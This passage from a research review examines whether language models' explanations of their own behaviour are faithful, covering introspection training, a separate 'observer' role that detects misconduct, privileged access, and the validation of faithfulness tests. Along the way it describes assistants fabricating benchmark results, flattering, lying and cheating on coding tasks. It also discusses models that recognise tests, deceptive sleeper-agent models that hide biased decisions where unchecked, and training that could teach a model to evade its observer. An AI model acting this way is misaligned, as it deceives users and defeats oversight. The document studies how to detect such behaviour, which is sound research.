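This worked less well. On the hint questions, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at identifying whether the hint was responsible rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus's 64%. Qwen3-8B showed no improvement. It had learned to mention the hint but not to recognise when the hint had changed its answer. When the hint was a user's opinion, it attributed its answer to the opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the answer and in 82% of cases where it had not.

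On everyday behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak simulators predict the effect of edits but misled strong ones. The strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation, and the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. The report format may partly explain these errors. The original reports contain measured results, so a model trained to write such reports has to state results for experiments it has not run, and it may learn to invent them.

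The scores may understate what the models learned, because a correct explanation may not settle whether a particular edit would matter. When Karvonen and colleagues looked only at behaviours with a single clear trigger, the trained models named the trigger more often than the untrained ones. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the correct answers.

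### Keeping up with a model that changes

Training a model to explain its behaviour also changes that behaviour. The labels describe the model before training, so a model that learned them perfectly would explain how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a trained model's explanations need not be outdated in this way.

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to say whether and how its response would change without a certain part of the prompt. This part was a hint, an instruction that framed a personal story in the first or third person, or a description of the user's role. All the labels came from the original model. A second term in the loss penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, but some drift remained, so for some questions the labels no longer described the trained model. On those questions, its explanations matched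 its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for personal stories and 63% for user roles. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than the trained model's.

In a further experiment, the researchers generated new labels at every training step and made a fixed share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when about 70% or more of the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour, and it collapsed at 60%. But Qwen still described its own behaviour more accurately than Llama 3.1 8B's after training on Llama's labels, which agreed with Qwen's original labels only 53% of the time. Its accuracy about itself was 69% with Llama's labels, compared with 88% with its own.

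The explanations also covered behaviour the model learned during the same training run. Guo and colleagues taught a model to answer nonsense questions about fictitious things, without showing it any explanations of those answers. It then predicted the effect of removing a hint from these questions with 90.5% accuracy. A model with the same explanation training that had never seen the nonsense questions predicted those effects only at chance level.

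They also copied the model's activations from one prompt into another. When this changed the model's answer, it usually changed the explanation in the same direction. The correlation between the two changes was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the explanation share much of their computation.

If this holds more widely, a developer could train a model to explain itself once and then ask it about side effects of later training, such as flattering users more. But Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one narrow task with one kind of cue. The question also named the part of the prompt to remove, so the model never had to find the cause itself.

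### A separate observer

A model trained to please users may be an unreliable judge of its own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) therefore adds a second role to a model, an *observer* that answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. Both roles use the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model computes its output. But training rewards the observer only for accuracy, and the observer's answers never enter the assistant's conversation.

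In the first stage of training, the observer learns from two kinds of question. For one kind, it predicts features of the assistant's next response. For the other, the researchers instruct the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The observer sees only the response, not the instruction, and has to describe the resulting behaviour. In the second stage, it learns to reason about harder questions, including ones made with the CHIVE pipeline.

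The researchers then tested an observer built on Qwen3.6-27B on five kinds of misconduct, none of which appeared in its training. In one case, a user asks which of two compilers produces faster programs, and the assistant claims to have run a benchmark that it never ran. Other tests cover flattery, lies, cheating on coding tasks, and estimates that shift when a donation to a good cause depends on them. The average AUROCs were:

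| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A larger outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The separate role helped, but most of the gain over the untrained assistant came from the training, which also made the assistant itself more reliable. The trained assistant scored 0.892 when asked directly. The researchers advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because this could teach it to evade the observer.

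The study covers a single model, and the cheating test has only 40 items. The scores in the table come from the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer when they responded immediately. When the models instead reasoned first and stated a probability in words, the observer scored 0.823 and the outside model 0.822. The researchers suspect that the answer format caused most of the observer's drop, but this has not been tested.

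### Privileged access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates *privileged access* with hunger, which people can usually recognise in themselves without watching how much they eat. A model would have privileged access if it had information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence lacks. If models do have it, training them to explain themselves could reveal things that no outside monitor could learn.

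An accurate self-report isn't enough to show privileged access. One model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, after writing a sentence. But when researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as well.

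In the standard test, from Binder and colleagues (2024), the target model and a different model are both trained on the same records of the target model's behaviour. Both then predict what the target model will do in new cases. If the target model predicts more accurately, it seems to be using information that isn't in the records.

#### Results in favour

Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations predicted that behaviour more accurately than other models trained on the same data.

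Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the test to a model's internals. They trained several models to describe what activates the features of Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of scores shows how closely the descriptions of new features matched existing labels. The second shows how well descriptions of whole activations, which the training did not cover, predicted where similar activity would occur (both out of 100):

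| Model writing the descriptions | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with help translating activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The target model beat Qwen and the much larger Llama, but its close relatives did about as well. Part of its advantage also came from receiving activations in its own format. Qwen and the larger Llama needed an extra layer to translate the target model's activations into their own, and training this layer in advance raised the larger Llama's score by 10 points on new features. Li and colleagues also found that the target model had an advantage in predicting how removing a hint would change its answer, a task where the input is ordinary text rather than activations.

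Mayne and colleagues ran a test that required no training. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In every family, the models' own explanations helped simulators more, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised simulatability gain, even when the other model was stronger. Some models might have benefited from seeing their own chains of thought, but the Gemma 3 models showed an advantage without writing any beforehand.

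The introspective oversight study reports the largest difference. Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, compared with 0.907 for the observer. An appendix gives the first model's best score as 0.663. But an outside model without this training scored 0.828, so something other than a lack of privileged access must have lowered the two models' scores, perhaps a poor fit between them and the training data. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the value of sharing the assistant's weights.

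Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options, such as hypothetical flats, according to randomly generated weights for each feature. The models then reported these weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have been just repeating common opinions about flats. The result doesn't quite establish privileged access, because an observer who saw enough of the choices could also estimate the weights.

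#### Results against

Karvonen and colleagues ran the standard test on CHIVE data with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on about 24,000 questions about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Zeng and colleagues also found no direct evidence of privileged access when they compared models. Binder and colleagues themselves found that models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would affect their own answers.

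Song and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), compared models' judgements about whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Similarity could also explain the positive results. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain. It concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show any awareness of how they process information. The good scores of closely related models in the Llama experiment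 fit this view.

#### Why the results disagree

The main comparisons differ in several ways:

| Study | What the model predicts or explains | Outsider | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Its behaviour in hypothetical situations | Trained on the same data | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint affects its answer | Trained on the same data | No |
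| Li and colleagues | Its internal features and the effect of removing a hint | Trained on the same data | Yes |
| Mayne and colleagues | Its decisions about records and dilemmas | Not trained on the target model's behaviour | Yes, small |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of edits on everyday behaviours | Trained on the same data | No |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Misconduct in its own responses | Trained on the same data | Yes, large but doubtful |

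Mayne and colleagues' test differs from the standard one in how much the outsider knows. Their outsider had never seen how the target model behaves and was explaining an answer of its own. An outsider with thousands of examples of the target model's decisions might have closed the gap of 1.7 to 4.3 points. Their result shows that explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them, but it is weaker evidence of privileged access than a win in the standard test would be.

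The type of prediction may matter too. A model that has to say how it would answer a multiple-choice question without the hint can in effect answer that question and report the result, while another model has to learn to imitate its answers from examples. On CHIVE, the model has to predict whether an edit would change how often a behaviour appears in long, varied responses, which it can't work out in a single step. This difference would explain why Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction with hints and Karvonen and colleagues found none on CHIVE data, even though both used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. It doesn't explain why Binder and colleagues found none with hints, though they used different models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

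Karvonen and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The effect may be fragile, or a broad set of behaviours may require much more training data, because both models have to learn what the target model generally does before any private information becomes useful. Larger training sets could test the second idea.

Drift during training is a less likely reason. The target model changes as it trains on its own behaviour, so its self-knowledge might no longer match the old labels, which would put it at a disadvantage. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its behaviour almost unchanged, it was no better at predicting the effects of edits.

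Guo and colleagues regard introspective coupling as a different and possibly stronger form of privileged access, because their model described changes in its behaviour that weren't in its training labels. But the model could also have done this by taking the shortcut of answering the question without the hint, since a changed model would then give its new answer.

#### Whether privileged access would be introspection

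Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to have privileged access to its internal states and to represent them as internal states, not just use them. They accept that Binder and colleagues' result meets the first condition, but say it doesn't meet the second because the model may only be simulating its own response.

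Singh and colleagues re-examined two other kinds of experiment that researchers had taken as evidence of introspection, but didn't repeat the comparison between a model and an outsider. In the first kind, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels about as well as the models or better, so the models didn't need to consult their activations.

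In the second, researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often detected the change and rarely raised false alarms on normal trials. But they also reported interference with their activations when the prompt only told them they were obsessed with the concept. When Singh and colleagues offered a manipulated prompt and manipulated activations as possible answers, the models couldn't reliably tell which had occurred, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

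A developer who only wants to predict a model's behaviour doesn't need introspection in this strong sense. Explaining the behaviour requires more, because a model can correctly predict its answer by simulating its own response without knowing what caused that answer.

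## How the tests themselves are checked

An explanation can pass a test by matching a model's behaviour without describing how the model works. A true explanation can also fail a test.

### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests based on inputs and outputs measure *self-consistency*, meaning that a model's statements agree with its behaviour, rather than faithfulness. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree on every input the tester tries. For example, Claude explained its addition as carrying the 1, but it used a different method that also gives the right total.

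The existing tests gave very different results when run on the same 11 open models and five tasks. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) suggests why. Every such test requires choosing comparison inputs, a way to assess the model's response to each, and a way to combine the assessments. Tests that differ in these choices can rank the same explanations differently.

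Some methods try to test more directly how the model reaches its answer. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), the model writes a structured intermediate result, and a fixed rule determines which decision should follow from it. The tester changes this result and checks whether the model's decision follows. If it doesn't, the model probably took a shortcut from the input to the decision. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which alters a model's internal activity, to compare what supports the answer with what supports the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. They call even this a measure of self-consistency, and say nobody knows how similar the processes behind the answer and the explanation must be for the explanation to count as faithful.

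The best reply to Parcalabescu and Frank is that their objection applies once a reader infers something about the model's process, for example that Gemma did the arithmetic and then discarded the result, and many explanations claim much less. When Karvonen and colleagues write that parameter names misled Gemma, they mean only that other names would have prevented most of the errors, and their reruns tested that directly. This reply seems right to the extent that people keep to the smaller claim. But even that claim usually covers more inputs than anyone has tested, so passing a test mainly supports it for inputs similar to the tested ones.

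### Objections to testing self-explanations

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests don't suit the explanations language models give of themselves. Most of these tests edit the input and compare the outputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues say this relies on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
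- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

They object to the first because the same model can give different answers and explanations on different runs. This is a good reason to distrust single runs, but repeating them largely solves the problem and also shows how much of the behaviour no explanation could predict.

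They object to the second because trivial changes in wording can alter an answer. A tester can make some harmless edits, measure how much the answers change, and require the edit that matters to have a larger effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves recommend treating sensitivity to wording as a separate source of variation. Doing so would improve the tests, so the objection is little reason to abandon them.

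The most serious part of the third objection is about independence. Factors often interact, and rerunning a test that assumes they don't will not fix it. The objection's other two points are weaker. A model may use knowledge from training to predict a sentiment even after a tester has removed every word that expresses one. But if the explanation cited those words, it should fail the test, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that models could game a test by exploiting hidden patterns in generated inputs, but they don't demonstrate this.

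Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt self-explanations because models lack access to the processes that produce their outputs. The evidence on whether models have privileged access to these processes is mixed, but testing an explanation doesn't depend on the answer, since an explanation can be right however the model produced it. Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather ask whether explanations help people make decisions. But they concede that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe, so faithfulness still needs testing.

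### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose a model refuses a loan to anyone who has defaulted before or who has a low income. An applicant has both problems, and the model truthfully explains that it refused because of the default and the low income. A tester then edits the application:

| Past default | Low income | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refused |
| No | Yes | Refused |
| Yes | No | Refused |
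| No | No | Approved |

Removing only one of the applicant's two problems doesn't change the decision. A test that changes one factor at a time will therefore show no effect for either, and an explanation that cites both will score no better than one that cites the applicant's postcode.

The tester can avoid this trap by also removing both problems together, or by starting from a good application and adding one problem at a time. *Shapley values*, on which CC-SHAP is based, do this systematically by averaging a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Let v be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it approves. The default then gets

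½ · [v(default only) − v(neither)] + ½ · [v(both) − v(low income only)] = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½

and the low income also gets ½. Both factors now receive credit. But if the model refused only applicants with both problems, the calculation would be ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0), which is again ½. The applicant would care a lot about the difference, because under one rule they have to fix both problems and under the other they can fix either. Only the full table distinguishes the two rules.

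The explanation is ambiguous in the same way. A simulator could read "because of the default and the low income" to mean that the model needed both reasons to reject the applicant, and would wrongly predict approval once the applicant had paid off the debt. The model could have prevented this by adding that either problem was enough for a rejection.

### Models whose reasons are known

The most direct way to check a test is to give it explanations that are known to be true or false. Forcing a model to defend an answer it didn't choose, as Chen and colleagues did, is a simple version. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, control the model's reasons more closely by editing the facts it relies on:

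1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Make two edited versions of the model. One has the false information that she is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation to fit each version.
4. Pick one version of the model and have the test score both explanations on it. The explanation that fits this version should score higher.

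They call the success rate *diagnosticity*:

diagnosticity = (pairs in which the true explanation scores higher + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

Random scores would give 0.5. Most of the tests they checked damage the explanation and measure how much less probable the answer becomes. *Filler Tokens* replaces the explanation with dots, *Early Answering* cuts it short, and *Adding Mistakes* inserts errors. *Paraphrasing* rewords the explanation, which should leave the answer alone. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Qwen 2.5 7B and the second for Gemma 2 9B:

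| Test | Checking facts | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early Answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| CC-SHAP, for chains of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

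Only Filler Tokens was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. A fourth task used analogies that hold for two reasons, either of which is sufficient. For example, Paris is to France as Athens is to Greece because each is its country's capital, but also because each is a city in that country. The edits often failed on this task, so Zaman and Srivastava consider its results unreliable.

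The success of Filler Tokens is less impressive than it looks. Both explanations in a pair are scored on the same model and question, and the dots that replace them are much the same, so the comparison depends on which explanation makes the answer more probable. In the main experiments, the edit was a statement placed in the prompt, and the false explanation contradicted it. Detecting such a contradiction is probably easier than detecting that an explanation has left out a real influence.

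The result for Simulatability is weak evidence about the simulation tests described earlier, because the simulator had to predict the original answer, not the answer to a counterfactual input. An explanation such as "No, Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer" reveals the original answer. The true and false explanations therefore help the simulator equally, which leads to ties and a score near 0.5. The first version of *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* counted ties as failures, so Simulatability scored close to 0 and no test scored above chance in every setting. People who cite the study as showing that all these tests are useless may have that version in mind.

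The method uses true and false explanations written in advance, so it can't check tests that require the model to write a new explanation for each edited input. Zaman and Srivastava give the word-insertion test as an example, and tests that use planted hints have the same problem. These are two of the most widely used kinds of test, and neither has been checked this way.

#### Comparing tests with human labels

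*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) checks tests against about 1,300 chains of thought that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful. On its logic questions, none of the tests that alter the reasoning or the answer options agreed well with the labels. The highest kappa for any of the four models was 0.30. Early Answering, the second-best test in Zaman and Srivastava's ranking, agreed with the labels less than expected by chance for two of the models.

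Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that another common test ranked the chains backwards. It removes one step of the reasoning at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability:

score = (1/T) · Σ | P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except step i) |

where T is the number of steps. A high score is supposed to mean that the model relied on what it wrote. But the AUROC was 0.349, well below chance. Among chains with correct answers, the faithful ones scored 0.23 on average and the unfaithful ones 0.41.

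Angdembay and colleagues' explanation is a version of the loan problem. A model that really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so either the written step or the model's own ability is enough to produce the answer. A model that only made up an argument for a given answer may be unable to fill in the missing step. The test would then count the made-up argument, but not the honest reasoning, as essential to the answer.

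Filler Tokens also removes reasoning, yet it did well in the other study. One likely reason is that Zaman and Srivastava compared two explanations of the same answer, so the difficulty of the question cancelled out. Angdembay and colleagues compared chains from different questions, so a low score may only mean that the question was easy.

The best detector in their study was GPT-4o mini, which simply read each chain and rated how unfaithful it seemed, with an AUROC of 0.782. But human labels are a doubtful standard, because people can't see a model's real reasoning either. The annotators probably knew which answers were wrong, and 69% of the chains they called unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. Predicting the labels only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of about 0.70. GPT-4o mini's ratings may also reflect people's ideas of what unfaithful reasoning looks like.

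Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the step-removal test on chains in which a hint had changed the answer without being mentioned, and the test ranked those backwards too. These labels don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they are noisy, because on roughly three quarters of the questions the model reached the right answer without the hint at least once in two more tries.

These findings also affect a defence of chains of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that many chains that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness, more than 50% of them for some models. The strength of this evidence depends on whether those tests can recognise a faithful chain.

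### A proxy for cases nobody can check

Karvonen and colleagues concede that people who can run the target model don't need a tool to predict the result of an edit in CHIVE, because they can make the edit and see what happens. They add that this is true of every test of behavioural explanations that gets its correct answers from prompt edits.

Karvonen and colleagues defend CHIVE as a proxy for cases where nobody can check an explanation. Explanations are most valuable in those cases, for instance when investigators want to know whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test, or whether it was reasoning about how a grader would score it. Anthropic frequently uses interpretability tools in its system cards, including for questions like these, but without the right answers, nobody knows how far to trust the tools. CHIVE asks questions of the same form, about why a model did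 something odd, in cases where an experiment can supply the answer. If a tool gets better at answering these questions, people have somewhat more reason to trust it elsewhere, and if it fails, that is a bad sign for the harder cases.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much the two kinds of case have in common, as Karvonen and colleagues say. They are fairly optimistic because many of CHIVE's edits affect how the model interprets its input, for example how it reads an ambiguous sentence, which involves its internal representations. However, a model's suspicion that it is being tested may be easier to read from its activations than the influence of a parameter name, for the same reason that hidden quirks are easier to read. In that case, a tool could fail on CHIVE and still be useful for detecting suspicion. Success on CHIVE also wouldn't guarantee that a tool can detect suspicion.

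### Averages and rare failures

A good average can hide serious failures, such as the highly misleading explanations that Mayne and colleagues found. Someone choosing between two models may care mainly about the average, but a good average doesn't help a person who was refused a loan on false grounds.

Breaking down a test's results can reveal weaknesses that the overall score hides. In Angdembay and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini had an overall AUROC of 0.782, but its AUROC was 0.830 on chains with correct answers and only 0.679 on chains with wrong ones. None of the purely algorithmic tests did detectably better than chance on the chains with wrong answers, which are the cases where an auditor most needs help.

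For rare failures, even a perfect record is limited evidence. If a share p of a model's explanations is badly misleading, the probability that n random tests find none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

so after 1,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. For a bank that makes a million decisions a year, that is 3,000 people. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real cases. Testers who want to find the worst failures need to search for them, for example with inputs where the likely real reason is one that a model would be trained not to give.

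### Models that recognise a test or have a reason to mislead

A planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, has a recognisable form, so a model could learn to mention these hints but not other influences. The narrow gains from training on hints are consistent with this, though they don't show that the model detected that it was being tested. More natural inputs may not solve the problem. Several of the datasets Mayne and colleagues used are public and date from the 1980s, so the models have probably seen them in training.

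Testers could check whether recognising a test affects the results by giving a model the same decision in an obvious test and in an ordinary conversation, then comparing how well its explanations predict its behaviour in each. However, the model may also detect the test in the "ordinary" conversation without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that CHIVE could screen for behaviour influenced by a suspicion of being tested.

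A model with a motive to mislead is even harder to test. Parcalabescu and Frank give the example of *sleeper agents*, models whose consistent answers and explanations could conceal hidden behaviour. Suppose a loan model favours one company's customers but always explains its decisions by income. To pass a test, it has to decide by income on the inputs the tester tries. The more varied those inputs are, the fewer chances it has to decide on any other basis, so testing restricts a deceptive model even if it doesn't expose it. But the model can still favour the company's customers wherever it predicts with confidence that nobody is checking.

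Training on consistency could make this worse. *Position* (2026) recommends using tests of chains of thought as training objectives, which should make honest mistakes less common. But such training could also teach a deceptive model which inconsistencies testers look for.

The checks with known causes don't cover this situation, because the edited models had no reason to conceal anything. Researchers could validate a test on models instructed to mislead, but results from Angdembay and colleagues suggest caution. They had seven models choose an answer first and then write reasoning to justify it. Simple classifiers could easily identify this reasoning from the models' activations, but they didn't help find reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful. Classifiers trained on reasoning influenced by unmentioned hints did help in some settings. Rationalising on request may therefore be a poor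 substitute for what models do unprompted, and a test that detects instructed deception could miss a model that misleads without being told to.
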